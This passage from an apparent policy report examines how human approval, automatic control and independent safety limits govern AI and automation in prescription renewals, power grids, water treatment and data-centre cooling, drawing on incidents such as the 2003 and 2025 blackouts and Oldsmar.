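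The state refused the next day. It said that a physician was approving every renewal, so the pilot already met the normal standard of care. It added that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, that Doctronic reports every month, and that the state can change or cancel the pilot at any time. The state also told KUER that the law had not required it to consult the board (*Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program*, 2026).

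This reply is convincing for stage one but does not settle the board's main worry, which applies most to stage three. If the pilot is safe now because of physician approval, the state needs separate evidence that it will be safe without that approval. The state offered to review the pilot's data with the board, which could help if it happens before stage two.

The two sides also compare the AI with different kinds of renewal. The board describes a careful reassessment, while Doctronic's application to the state says clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient or after a standard set of questions. Both kinds surely exist, but the pilot has no comparison group to show which is more common in Utah or how often two independent physicians would object to an ordinary doctor's renewals. If they would object to 5 percent of those renewals, the AI's record would look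 good.

Alan Smith, the family physician who chairs the board, told the Associated Press that when he sees patients after six months, their circumstances have often changed. He was particularly worried about blood thinners. The state has since removed several medicines from the list, including one for irregular heartbeats. Zach Boyd, who heads the AI office, thinks the AI has, if anything, been too cautious. The high share of unnecessary referrals supports his view, although a system that refers too many easy cases can still miss a dangerous one.

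Eric Bressman, a professor of medicine at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that Utah should have demanded data on renewals before the launch. Doctronic's application relied on its own scientists' study of 500 urgent-care video visits, in which the AI's treatment plan matched the doctor's in 99.2 percent of cases. Diagnosing a new complaint is a different task from noticing that an old prescription has become unsafe.

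### The case from access to care

Doctronic's strongest argument is that many people in Utah struggle to see a doctor. All but five of the state's counties have a shortage of primary care physicians in at least some areas, according to the company's application, and rural counties typically have fewer than one provider per 1,000 residents. Patients who cannot get a renewal may stop taking a medicine they need. A $4 service that is open all night could plausibly prevent more harm than it causes, just as AI eye screening can do more good than harm even though it misses some cases.

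Utah has no evidence comparable to the randomised trial of eye screening, which showed that more young people got tested. In its status update, the state wrote that it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits, because most of those measurements belong to later stages. It had heard anecdotal reports of round-the-clock service, support in several languages and more thorough medical histories. Better evidence would show how many users would otherwise have gone without their medicine and how many would have phoned their doctor.

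Michelle Mello, a health policy scholar at Stanford, warns that some patients may also miss chances for preventive care because they have fewer visits, according to *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, from the university's Freeman Spogli Institute. The limit on repeated renewals reduces this risk but does not remove it.

Mello considers most of the medicines low-risk and is more concerned about "scope creep", according to Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*. Utah has already allowed a second company, Legion Health, to renew some psychiatric medicines. In October it approved three more pilots, which could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*). The new programme covers acne care and physical therapy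 after childbirth as well as renewals, and this time the state announced outside evaluators (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). Experience with renewals provides little evidence about whether AI can safely choose a new treatment.

### A draft law on what counts as review

The Utah Legislature requires the AI office to report its findings and recommend legislation before 30 November each year. On 24 November 2026, the office and State Representative Dave Shallenberger published a draft law on clinical AI for the 2027 session. At the start of December the draft had no bill number, and the office was asking for comments, calling it "not set in stone", according to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026).

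The draft sorts clinical AI into three classes by what the system does before a clinician decides. The last column, which is an interpretation and not part of the draft, applies these classes to Doctronic's stages.

| Class | What the system does | Likely fit |
|---|---|---|
| Assistive | Takes no clinical action without a licensed provider's "affirmative decision" | Stage one |
| Directive | Acts before a provider reviews the case, under an approved written protocol | Stage two |
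| Integrated autonomous | Diagnoses, treats or prescribes "without meaningful review" | Stage three |

Under the draft, a review is meaningful only if a licensed provider judges "the specific output for the specific individual" before the patient receives it and is free to change or reject it. Five practices do not count:

- checking only a sample of the outputs, as in stage three;
- checking an output after it has reached the patient, as in stage two;
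- confirming only that the system ran or that a form is complete;
- letting an output go ahead unless the clinician stops it;
- relying on a clinician who is too overloaded, rushed or poorly informed to judge the case.

This is very close to the orange rule. Under it, a veto window doesn't count as approval, and neither does sign-off by someone too rushed to consider each case. An inspector could check most of this by using a system's logs to see whether a physician approved each renewal before the pharmacy received it.

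It is harder to check whether physicians have enough time and information. In stage one, a physician approves each renewal in advance, but if the medicine requires a blood test and the physician cannot see the result, the approval might fail the draft's test for meaningful review. In the five-month data, physicians asked for more information in 9 percent of the recommended renewals, which suggests at least some of them noticed what was missing. Even a review that meets every condition can miss errors, as it often did in Chanda and colleagues' experiment.

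The draft would allow directive and integrated autonomous systems, which act before a human reviews their decisions, to operate under a temporary agreement like Doctronic's, with regular audits and no waiver of malpractice liability. Stages two and three could therefore go ahead, but the state could no longer call their checks meaningful review. Because the agreements are temporary, even a system that did well would need another change in the law before it could prescribe alone permanently.

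## Electricity grids: which decisions can wait for an operator

On an electricity grid, some decisions have to take effect within a tenth of a second, while others can wait for hours. Engineers automated the fastest decisions long before AI, so a person can make the final decision only in the slower ones. Grid operators have begun to use AI recommendations for some of these.

### Who acts, and how fast

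A grid's frequency and voltage must stay within narrow limits. Frequency is how many cycles the current completes each second, 50 in Europe and 60 in North America. It falls when customers use more power than generators supply, and rises when they use less. Voltage varies from place to place and depends largely on reactive power, which flows back and forth between lines and equipment without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage nearby, while lightly loaded lines tend to raise it.

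The times in the table are typical and vary between grids.

| Time available | Action | Who or what acts |
|---|---|---|
| Fractions of a second | Disconnect a line or transformer that has a short circuit | Protective relays |
| Up to a few seconds | Cut off blocks of customers when frequency falls too far | Automatic load shedding |
| Seconds to a few minutes | Raise or lower generators' output to restore frequency | Automatic controllers |
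| Minutes to an hour | Reroute power, call on reserve plants, order customers cut off | Control-room operators |
| Hours to days | Choose which plants will run, plan switching and maintenance | Planners and operators |

A protective relay measures current and voltage and opens a circuit breaker when they cross a set limit. Utilities were installing relays made of coils and springs in the early twentieth century. In this report's terms, these relays are fully automated, although they contain no AI. An engineer decides in advance how a relay will act by choosing its settings.

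A person can make the final decision in a particular case only if

time to notice + time to decide + time to act < time until the harm is done

Suppose an operator needs 30 seconds to notice a problem, a minute to choose a response and 30 seconds to carry it out. Two minutes is fast enough for a line that will overheat in ten minutes, but far too slow for a short circuit.

Because a failure may leave no time to respond, operators arrange the grid beforehand to survive the loss of any single line, transformer or generator. This precaution, called the N-1 rule, does not cover two unrelated failures in quick succession. *4 July 2025 grid incident in the Czech Republic* (2026), by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, describes such a case. A wire broke and a major line disconnected, then a couple of minutes later generation fell unexpectedly and other lines became increasingly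 overloaded. Two minutes is about the shortest time in which the operator in the example could respond.

### Harm that outlasts the outage

Power usually returns within a day, but some people die before it does. In *Lights Out* (2012), the epidemiologists Brooke Anderson and Michelle Bell estimated that the August 2003 blackout caused about 90 extra deaths in New York City. During an outage, home medical equipment can stop working, lifts and air conditioning fail, and people who run petrol generators indoors can die of carbon monoxide poisoning.

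Equipment can also be damaged beyond repair. Manufacturers build large transformers to order, and a replacement can take years to arrive. Disconnecting a transformer early may cause an outage, but crews can often reconnect it the same day. The relay's automatic action therefore usually replaces a possible irreversible harm with a reversible one, which is a good reason to let it act without approval. This becomes a bad trade when many relays disconnect equipment at once and the grid collapses.

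The two blackouts below, neither caused by AI, are useful examples because the operators in Ohio had plenty of time but lacked the facts, while those in Spain ran out of time.

### Ohio, 2003: an hour to act and no alarms

At 14:14 on 14 August 2003, a bug stopped the alarm software in the control room of FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility. According to the 2004 final report of the US-Canada task force, the operators did not know that their alarms had failed. Technicians restarted the computers at 15:08 but did not ask the operators whether the alarms were working again.

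Meanwhile, three high-voltage lines sagged into trees and disconnected at 15:05, 15:32 and 15:41. Each loss pushed more power onto the remaining lines. People at neighbouring control rooms phoned about signs of trouble, but FirstEnergy's operators saw no alarms and discounted the calls. The regional coordinator, which should have provided a second check, also lacked a working model of the grid for most of the afternoon.

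A fourth line disconnected just before 16:06. The failure then spread too fast for anyone to stop it, and within roughly seven minutes about 50 million people in eight US states and Ontario had lost power.

The task force concluded that cutting off 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before the fourth line failed, about 2.4 percent of the 61,800 megawatts eventually lost, could have prevented the wider blackout. Cutting off so many customers would still have been hard, because it would certainly have harmed them to prevent a larger blackout that might not have happened. But the operators had the authority, and they had an hour to act after the first line failed, so a human decision could have been enough if the alarms had worked.

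AI recommendations could fail in the same way. If the software and the operator's screen use the same faulty data, the operator has nothing to check the recommendation against. Silence from the software is especially dangerous because it can mean either that the grid is healthy or that the software has stopped. Operators need a clear signal when a tool fails and a separate source of measurements that they are willing to believe over the tool.

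### Spain and Portugal, 2025: 84 seconds

On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power in the first European blackout caused by excessively high voltage. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing on the official investigation, and POWER Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* describe the sequence of events.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03–12:08 and 12:19–12:22 | Power oscillates across the grid, and operators act to calm it |
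| 12:32:00 | Voltage begins to rise at many points in Spain |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, cutting off 355 MW of generation |
| 12:33:16 | Another 727 MW disconnects near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Another 928 MW disconnects in several provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France disconnects |

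Operators had 57 seconds from the start of the voltage rise until the first large disconnection, and 84 seconds until the peninsula was cut off. The rise was hard to recognise as an emergency at first, because voltages had just settled within the normal range. *Informe final sobre el apagón del 28-04-2025 en España y Portugal* (2026), a blog post that reprints part of the investigation report, records that voltage in Spain was more than 10 percent above its nominal value for only 16 seconds. Europe's incident scale counts a voltage violation only after 30 seconds.

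The collapse was self-reinforcing. Many wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to the electricity they produced. When their output fell, they absorbed less, and voltage rose. Other plants then disconnected to protect themselves, which reduced absorption further. ENTSO-E (2026) attributed the collapse to many interacting factors, including gaps in voltage control, the earlier oscillations and the disconnections.

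Spain had shunt reactors that could have lowered the voltage. These are large coils that absorb reactive power, and operators connected and disconnected them by hand. They had disconnected some a few minutes earlier, when the oscillations made voltage dip. At 12:32, about 58 percent of the reactors' capacity was connected, and operators had no time to connect the rest. The panel recommended controlling the reactors automatically, which would take this final decision away from people. That does not require AI, since a simple controller can connect a reactor when voltage passes a limit.

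Reactors alone might not have prevented the cascade. The Spanish grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), argued that the reactors worked correctly but could not replace the continuous voltage control that certain power plants were required to provide. Red Eléctrica had an interest in blaming the plants, but the panel also found that several large generators had not met the reactive power requirements. The panel's simulations showed that larger reactive power reserves could have prevented the cascade, and it called for both automatic reactors and better control at the plants.

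Automation also failed to stop the collapse. Load shedding started as planned in both countries, but engineers had designed it mainly for low frequency caused by a shortage of power, and this collapse was driven by high voltage. Cutting off customers can even raise voltage by reducing the load on the lines. Some plants also had protection settings that were below the required limits or that disconnected them instantly instead of letting a brief spike pass. Nobody could have reviewed those disconnections as they happened, but an engineer could have reviewed the settings months earlier, and the panel recommended that grid operators do so.

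Operators had more time earlier in the day. POWER Magazine reports that voltage had become more variable from about 9:00. According to a review by the research institute EPRI, sponsored by the power companies Iberdrola and Endesa, fewer large conventional generators that could control voltage were online than at any other time in recent years. pv magazine reports that operators also had no live display of the gap between the reactive power the grid needed and what generators were supplying. Operators could have decided to run more of these generators hours before the collapse, but they would have needed to see the shortage.

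The operators' response to the oscillations shows why this is difficult. They cut exports and reconnected lines, which calmed the oscillations but raised the voltage. A tool that simulated several kinds of danger at once might have warned them about the higher voltage, although the investigation does not establish that a warning would have changed their decision.

### How a control room gets AI recommendations

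TenneT, the Dutch grid operator, uses a tool called GridOptions to plan the next day's switching. GridOptions uses search and optimisation rather than a chatbot or a trained neural network. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the first AI-based decision-support tool in a transmission control room. The paper is part of AI4REALNET, a European research project on AI for power grids, railways and air traffic.

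The tool addresses congestion, which occurs when a line would have to carry more power than it safely can. Operators can often relieve it by changing connections inside a substation, where lines meet at metal bars called busbars. Opening the switch between two busbars makes power take different routes. This costs far less than paying power plants to change their output, but there are too many combinations of connections for a person to try.

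The first version of the tool described in *GridOptions Tool* (Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, 2024) covered nine substations and allowed at most three open busbar switches at a time. In the evening, it took in a model of the grid and forecasts of the power entering and leaving each point the next day. It then simulated every permitted arrangement for each period, first with all equipment working and then with each possible single failure.

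A fast approximation makes this feasible. If line B fails, a known share of its power moves to line A:

new flow on A = old flow on A + D × old flow on B

D is the share of B's flow that moves to A when B fails. Suppose A carries 60 megawatts, B carries 50, and D is 0.4. If B fails, A will carry 60 + 0.4 × 50 = 80 megawatts. If A's limit is 75, it will be overloaded, at 107 percent of that limit. Now suppose that opening a busbar switch lowers A's normal flow to 50 and, for simplicity, changes nothing else. After the same failure, A will carry 70 megawatts, or 93 percent of its limit, so the new arrangement passes.

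The software keeps the arrangements that stay within limits longest and links them into plans for the whole day. It scores each plan on line loading, the number of changes and the number of open switches. Because these goals conflict, it repeats the search with many different weightings, then picks 20 to 30 plans that differ from one another. TenneT's standard simulation software checks these plans in more detail.

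The operator sees a table that compares the plans hour by hour, showing each plan's heaviest line loading, how many substations need changes and how many busbar switches will be open. Yellow and red mark values above warning levels. The table includes the default plan of leaving every busbar switch closed, which operators prefer when it is safe. The operator then chooses a plan and can take into account anything they have learned since the calculation began. TenneT allowed about an hour for the calculation, which is acceptable the evening before but would be too slow during a cascading failure.

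### Results and remaining gaps

Viebahn and colleagues found that the plans were significantly better than both making no changes and using the strategies operators already knew. *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (2025) reports that even simple GridOptions strategies could reduce line congestion by 10 to 20 percent. These results are good reasons to show operators the plans, but they do not measure how often an operator would notice a bad one, the catch rate that the experiments with doctors tried to estimate.

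Leyli-abadi and colleagues argue that showing evidence for and against several options helps operators avoid trusting the software too much or too little. That is plausible, but when Spitzer and colleagues showed radiologists a ranked list of diagnoses, they usually followed the first choice even when it was wrong. TenneT's table may work better because it shows the trade-offs between plans, and because operators may judge switching better than doctors judge an unfamiliar diagnosis. A test with deliberately flawed plans would help settle the question.

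The operator can also choose only from the plans on the screen, and most software searches only some of the possible plans because there are so many. Even with only ten possible arrangements in each hour, there are 10²⁴ plans for a day. *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning* (Groeneveld, Muñoz and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that divides the day into stretches during which the arrangement stays the same. If operators allow at most three changes, there are only 2,048 ways to divide 24 hours, and the software can look for the best arrangement within each stretch.

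On real data from a highly congested day on the Dutch grid, this method found all the best trade-offs within the set limits in under three minutes, not counting the preparatory simulations. A widely used kind of search, which evolves better plans from earlier ones, had missed some of the plans with few changes and no overloads. An operator given only that search's list could have reviewed every plan carefully without seeing the best ones.

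Groeneveld and colleagues add that a plan can pass their overload check and still have problems with voltage or stability. GridOptions runs a fuller simulation on its shortlist, but that also examines the grid at separate moments and does not follow a disturbance second by second. A row in the table that shows no problems is therefore evidence against overloaded lines, but much weaker evidence against a collapse like the one in Spain.

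Operators can improve the software by explaining why they reject its suggestions. Westerbeck, Merz and colleagues (2026), in *Constraints for real world transmission topology optimization in transmission grids*, showed switching arrangements to operators and asked whether they would use them and, if not, why. They turned the answers into rules for the software. This makes later suggestions more practical, but a rule learned from a mistaken rejection would hide a good plan from every later operator.

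Wider use will take more work. A report for the British system operator NESO found that the more detailed simulations in such tools were still too slow for same-day or day-ahead planning, and that minimal user interfaces made the tools less effective in control rooms. Leyli-abadi and colleagues write that GridOptions also needs better measures of its own uncertainty and reliability, and that it should be shown to work well as an adviser before anyone considers letting it share control.

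Other researchers are working on giving operators advice faster. *Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero* (2022) describes a demonstration system that searches for switching actions once a problem has appeared, checks whether the grid could then survive another failure, and leaves the choice to the operator. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026), a survey of newer AI agents, describes a dispatch assistant called GAIA that also only gives advice. In real time, an operator may have only a minute or two to approve an action, which is probably enough to check only one or two options. Preparing and reviewing responses the day before may be safer than asking for approval in the middle of an emergency.

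AI agents can also do more of the slow work. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (2026) describes agents that turn an engineer's request into simulations and summarise the results. The paper treats human oversight as a requirement, partly because of the EU's AI Act. An engineer has time to check such a study, but needs access to the simulations themselves, because even a clear summary can leave out an important failure.

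### American utilities and New York's inquiry

In the United States, utilities mostly use AI where people have time to review the results. For example, they use it to forecast demand and decide which equipment to maintain first (Wilden, 2026, *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand*). The Texas grid operator ERCOT is working with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on machine learning for planning new grid connections (Walton, 2026, *Machine Learning Curves*).

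Larson (2026) reports in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* that the Energy Department's Genesis Mission, a programme to apply AI to science and energy, funds tools for managing grid operations, speeding up connection studies and supporting operators in real time. Only the real-time support works on a timescale close to the minutes an operator may have to act. The funding shows what the department hopes to develop, but not whether the tools make a grid safer.

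Even slow uses of AI can affect urgent decisions. If a forecast of the next day's demand is too low, planners may schedule too few power plants, and an operator may have to choose the following afternoon which customers to cut off. Because a bad forecast can leave the operator with fewer options, reviewing it the evening before helps keep the operator's later decision meaningful.

Such reviews need records, but one expert told Wilden that most utilities would be unable to trace what information an AI system had used, what it had done and why. Without such records, an engineer investigating a bad forecast may be unable to tell whether the fault lay with the data, the software or the person who approved the forecast.

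New York's Public Service Commission opened an inquiry into utilities' use of AI on 17 September 2026. It gave electric, gas and water companies 60 days to list every use of AI in their operations and disclose their policies and procedures, according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*. The order begins by collecting information and does not find any utility at fault, although the headline calls it an audit. The commission plans to compare the companies' procedures with accepted standards for governing AI.

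Regulators were concerned about invented outputs, cyberattacks, configuration errors and systems that fail in unfamiliar conditions. Most examples of current use do not involve direct control of the grid. Utilities predict outages and electricity use, and the New York Power Authority analyses drone data to manage vegetation near its lines. Consolidated Edison, which serves New York City, uses AI for customer service, inspections, mapping and finding possible equipment faults early.

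The order's definition of AI covers systems that make "predictions, recommendations, or decisions". This is broad enough to include a forecast that causes trouble later, but it doesn't distinguish advice from automatic action. To apply the orange rule, the commission would need each utility to report which systems can act without approval, how long a person has to intervene in the others, and what that person can see.

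## Water treatment and industrial plant: advice, automatic control and physical limits

Operational technology is the computers and controllers that run pumps, valves and other physical equipment. Much of it works more slowly than a power grid, so an operator often has time to consider a change before making it. But a wrong chemical dose at a water treatment plant can injure people before anyone notices.

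### How a water works controls a dose

Many water treatment plants add sodium hydroxide, also known as lye, to make water less acidic and protect the pipes from corrosion. A pump injects the lye, and a sensor further along the pipe measures the water's pH, a scale on which 7 is neutral and higher numbers are more alkaline. An operator chooses a target pH, called the setpoint. A controller speeds up the pump when the measured pH is below the setpoint and slows it down when the pH is above it. An alarm sounds if the pH leaves a safe range.

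The amount of lye also has to follow the flow of water:

pump rate = dose × water flow

At a dose of 10 milligrams per litre and a flow of one million litres an hour, the pump must deliver 10 kilograms of lye an hour. If someone types 100 instead of 10, the controller will signal the pump to deliver 100 kilograms an hour. If the water stops and the pump keeps running, concentrated lye collects in the pipe, so engineers often wire the pump to run only when water is flowing.

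In April 2007, a malfunction at the treatment plant in Spencer, Massachusetts, released too much lye into the water, and dozens of residents went to hospital with burns or rashes, according to CBS News' *Lye In Water Blamed For Burns, Rashes*. The review *The Safety of Fluoride Compounds and Their Effect on the Human Body* records that over-fluoridated drinking water poisoned as many as 296 people in Alaska in the 1990s. Too little disinfectant can be just as harmful, because poorly disinfected water spreads disease. Flushing the pipes afterwards does not undo the harm to people who have already drunk the water or showered in it.

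### Proposing a setpoint or writing it to the controller

Suppose an AI model predicts that heavy rain will make tomorrow's water more acidic, and calculates that the pH setpoint should rise from 7.4 to 7.6. If the AI only proposes the new setpoint, nothing changes until an operator enters it. The operator can test a sample by hand first, or may remember that the plant is about to switch to a different well. If the AI writes the setpoint to the controller itself, the pump responds at once, and the operator may learn of the change only from a graph or an alarm.

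In both designs, the controller makes many small pump adjustments without human approval. Under the orange rule, a person makes the final decision, which here is the choice of setpoint.

Approval adds little protection if the AI and the operator depend on the same sensor. If a dirty pH probe reads too low, the controller adds more lye than the water needs, the AI may recommend still more, and the low reading on the operator's screen makes both look correct. The operator can check the reading independently with a second sensor or a hand-tested sample.

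Approving the setpoint also does not protect against equipment that fails later. In 2021, a faulty valve in Oxford, Massachusetts, let too much potassium hydroxide into the water. Aquarion Water Company investigated after a customer reported "slippery" shower water and a rash, according to WaterWorld's *Mass. penalizes Aquarion Water Company for drinking water violation*. It found a pH as high as 11, compared with the usual 7 to 7.5. Each whole step in pH is a tenfold change, so the water at its peak was thousands of times more alkaline than normal.

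### The 2025 guidance on AI in operational technology

In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its Australian counterpart published joint guidance with the National Security Agency, the FBI and agencies from Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) sets out four principles for the owners and operators of critical infrastructure:

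- understand AI, including its particular risks, and train staff to work with it;
- consider whether AI suits the task, since an established technology may do the job;
- establish governance, testing and clear responsibilities;
- build in human oversight and ways to fail safely.

The risks the agencies name include drift, in which a model becomes less accurate because conditions no longer resemble its training data. A dosing model trained on river water might drift when the works starts using a new well. Poor explainability is another risk, because it makes it hard to diagnose errors and audit decisions. The agencies consider it an open question whether current tools for explaining AI are adequate for this kind of plant. They also warn that false alarms can distract operators, and that staff who rely on AI may lose the skill to run equipment by hand, a concern the Polish colonoscopy study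 also raised. They suggest training staff to check the AI's output against other sensors and their own senses.

The agencies distinguish between passive AI, which makes recommendations, and active AI, which directly influences control. They suggest putting passive AI's recommendations through the plant's existing process for approving changes. They urge caution with active AI because a problem can escalate before operators know about it. Where AI updates the control logic, they want safety thresholds or readings from other sensors to trigger human intervention. They advise plants to "limit" active control without a human in the loop, which is weaker than advising a ban.

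The guidance is firmer about language models, which can invent plausible but false information. It states that AI such as these models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. It is less clear how far this warning extends to other kinds of AI. The guidance also notes, without objecting, that some modern controllers run small predictive models for tasks such as "maintaining a known safe state".

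There is a good technical reason to treat language models differently from some other machine-learning models. Bye (2026) points out in *AI and Operational Boundaries*, a paper on nuclear plants, that some machine-learning models can be tested much like ordinary software because they give the same output for the same input. A language model that is right 94 percent of the time may be good enough for some uses, but nuclear process control requires failure rates of around one in a million.

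Every process that uses AI should also be able to revert to ordinary automation or manual control. The agencies advise operators to decide in advance how poorly the AI must perform before this happens. Ordinary automation is probably the safer fallback if staff are out of practice at manual control. But automation can fail too, so a plant that relies on AI should still schedule shifts without it.

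The agencies also prefer plants to send data out to an AI system without giving it lasting access to the plant network. If the connection is strictly one-way, the AI can advise but cannot change a setpoint. This is more dependable than instructing the AI to wait for approval. However, water companies have no legal duty to follow the guidance.

### Oldsmar, 2021: a dangerous setting reversed

On 5 February 2021, an operator at the water works in Oldsmar, Florida, saw the setting for sodium hydroxide rise from about 100 to 11,100 parts per million. The local sheriff described an intrusion lasting three to five minutes, Good Morning America reported. The operator immediately restored the proper level and alerted a supervisor, according to Route Fifty's *Florida city water cyber incident allegedly caused by employee error* (2023). About five hours earlier, an employee had noticed someone connecting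 remotely but was not concerned because colleagues often did so.

News of an attempted mass poisoning spread around the world, and American officials cited it for years as a reason to spend more on cybersecurity. In 2023 Al Braithwaite, the city manager during the incident, called it a "non-event" resolved in two minutes. He told a panel that the FBI had concluded "it didn't happen", according to FOX 13 News' *'Hack' of Oldsmar water plant reported two years ago*. He said the employee praised for catching the change had probably made it.

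The FBI's own statement was more cautious. CyberScoop's *Did someone really hack into the Oldsmar, Florida, water treatment plant?* reports that the FBI said it had been unable to confirm a targeted intrusion, which does not rule one out. The sheriff's office still described the case as open. Water-ISAC, which shares security information among water utilities, had earlier suggested a typing error. Someone who meant to change 100 to 111 but failed to delete the two zeros would have entered 11,100. This matches the sheriff's figure exactly, which makes the theory plausible but does not prove it.

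People often cite the incident, which did not involve AI, as a success for human oversight because an alert operator reversed a dangerous setting. But if Braithwaite is right, a person also caused the danger, and it was lucky that the operator was still looking at the screen. Software that refused any setting above 200 parts per million, for example, would have blocked the dangerous setting whether it came from a typing error, an intruder using the operator's screen or a faulty AI recommendation that the operator had approved.

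Other safeguards might have acted if the operator had missed the change. Braithwaite said that alarms would have alerted staff in time to correct it, according to ASCE's *Cyberattack on Florida water treatment facility should prompt security assessments* (2021). Officials also told the public that several safety systems would have prevented any real harm. This is plausible, but officials had good reason to be reassuring, and the operator reversed the change too quickly for the incident to test those systems.

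The size of a pump also limits the dose it can deliver. The new setting was 111 times the old one, but some design rules limit a pump's capacity to about ten times the expected dose. A pump of that size could not have delivered that much lye, though even ten times the normal dose could hurt people.

### Google's data centres: from advice to direct control

In 2016, Google and its AI company DeepMind introduced a system that recommended more energy-efficient cooling settings for Google's data centres. Operators checked the recommendations and put them into effect themselves. Gamble and Gao (2018) report in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* that the operators learned useful practices from the system, such as spreading the cooling work across more machines, but that carrying out its recommendations took too much effort and supervision. The operators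 asked whether the system could save as much energy without them making the changes by hand.

By August 2018, the AI was controlling the cooling directly in several data centres. Every five minutes, it takes readings from thousands of sensors. Neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect energy use and temperature, and the system chooses the combination that should use the least energy within its safety limits. The local control system checks the chosen actions before carrying them out.

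That cycle repeats 288 times a day. If an operator spent one minute approving each set of actions, approval would take almost five hours a day, and it is hard to believe that anyone would still be reading carefully by the end. Google replaced case-by-case approval with eight safety mechanisms:

| When | Mechanism |
|---|---|
| Before an action | The AI discards actions in which it has low confidence |
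| Before an action | The cloud software and the local control system each check the action against their own limits |
| During operation | Software continuously monitors whether the AI breaks a safety limit |
| During operation | The cloud software and the plant stay in constant communication |
| After a problem | The system switches automatically to a neutral state |
| After a problem | The handover is gradual, to avoid sudden changes |
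| After a problem | Ordinary rule-based control takes over |
| At any time | An operator can override the AI |

Operators define the safety limits in the cloud software and can leave AI control whenever they choose, so a human is on the loop. Google also kept the AI within a narrower operating range than it might have used, accepting smaller energy savings for safety, and planned to widen the range later.

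Gamble and Gao report that the improvement in cooling efficiency over the period before AI control grew from 12 percent at launch to around 30 percent after nine months. These are the company's own figures. They do not show how much of the gain came from removing approval, because there was no comparison with similar data centres where operators still carried out the AI's advice. Gamble and Gao also do not report how often the checks blocked an action or an operator took over.

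Public evidence about later years is limited. Data Centre Magazine (2026) describes the technology as deployed across Google's data centres worldwide and credits it with cutting cooling energy by 40 percent. But it dates the deployment from 2016, when the system only gave advice, so it doesn't establish how widely direct control has spread.

### Why recoverable errors made the change easier

Most mistakes in data-centre cooling are brief and cost little. If the AI chooses an inefficient setting, Google wastes some electricity until a later cycle corrects it. By the earlier cost calculation, having an operator review every cycle for such small errors would probably cost more than it saved.

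A complete loss of cooling could damage servers or interrupt services that many people depend on. Engineers set operating limits and an automatic return to ordinary control to stop a small error from becoming a large one. The errors are therefore recoverable partly because of these safeguards, as well as the nature of a data centre.

Engineers at a water works can limit the harm from a wrong dose by holding treated water in a tank until a second sensor has confirmed its pH. A wrong dose then wastes a tank of water, whereas the same error can burn customers if the water goes straight to them. The case for letting AI write the setpoint is therefore much stronger at a works with a holding tank than at one without, even if both use identical software.

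### Safety systems that limit both people and AI

An independent safety system has its own sensors and means of stopping the plant, and it acts regardless of who gave the dangerous command. At a water works, it might stop the water and chemical pumps when the pH goes out of range, then call an operator. A qualified person must inspect the plant before restarting it. This division of labour is sensible because operators can usually reverse a shutdown, while restarting too early could send harmful water to customers.

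Such limits apply to staff as well. Operators sometimes need to run a pump in manual mode for testing, which can bypass the automatic shutdown. A timer that switches the pump off within an hour protects customers if the operator forgets to.

Other limits are physical, such as the size of a day tank, which holds a small working supply of a liquid chemical. Idaho's rules, reproduced by Justia, define a day tank as one that holds no more than 30 hours' supply. At ten times the normal rate, a full tank would be empty within three hours, which limits the total overdose but not its concentration in the water.

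A treatment plant can also choose a less dangerous chemical. After the accident in Spencer, the Boston-area water authority explained that it raised pH with sodium carbonate instead of lye. It also said that its feeders weighed the chemical continuously, and that it had backup pH sensors and a control room that was always staffed (MWRA, 2007).

The Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), a British professional body, describes a "safety jacket" of fixed rules meant to keep a plant's AI within safe limits. In *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), the IET expects many systems to need this kind of layer. It also cites an international technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, which distinguishes between using AI inside a safety function and using a conventional safety function to protect equipment that AI controls.

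The conventional safety function is much easier to defend. Bye suggests that people might be able to use an unsafe AI safely if it has limited inputs and outputs and a separate system prevents serious consequences. Engineers then need to prove that the separate system works, which is a more familiar task than proving that a neural network will never make a dangerous choice.

The IET warns, however, that AI may call on the safety system more often. For events that are rare, the effect is simple to calculate:

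accidents per year = dangerous situations per year × chance that the safety system fails each time

Suppose a safety system fails once in every 1,000 times it has to act. If ordinary control creates a dangerous situation once every ten years, accidents will happen once every 10,000 years on average. If an AI saves money by running the plant closer to its limits and creates such a situation every year, accidents will happen once every 1,000 years, ten times as often, even though the safety system is as reliable as before.

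Independent limits also miss errors that look normal. A pH setpoint that is slightly too low may never trigger an alarm, yet over months it could corrode old pipes and put lead in the water. Human review is more useful for such slow errors because people have time to study laboratory results and question the setpoint. Shutting down is not always safe, since a town without water cannot fight fires. A plant with a single source of water may need an alarm and a quick human decision instead of an automatic stop.

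### The nuclear regulator's autonomy levels

The 2023 *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sorts possible uses of AI by how much they rely on people. The table follows the plan, except for the last column, which is an interpretation.

| Level | NRC's name | What the AI does | Human role |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | AI not used | Nothing | Not applicable |
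| 1 | Insight | Helps with work that would not affect plant safety, security or control | Varies |
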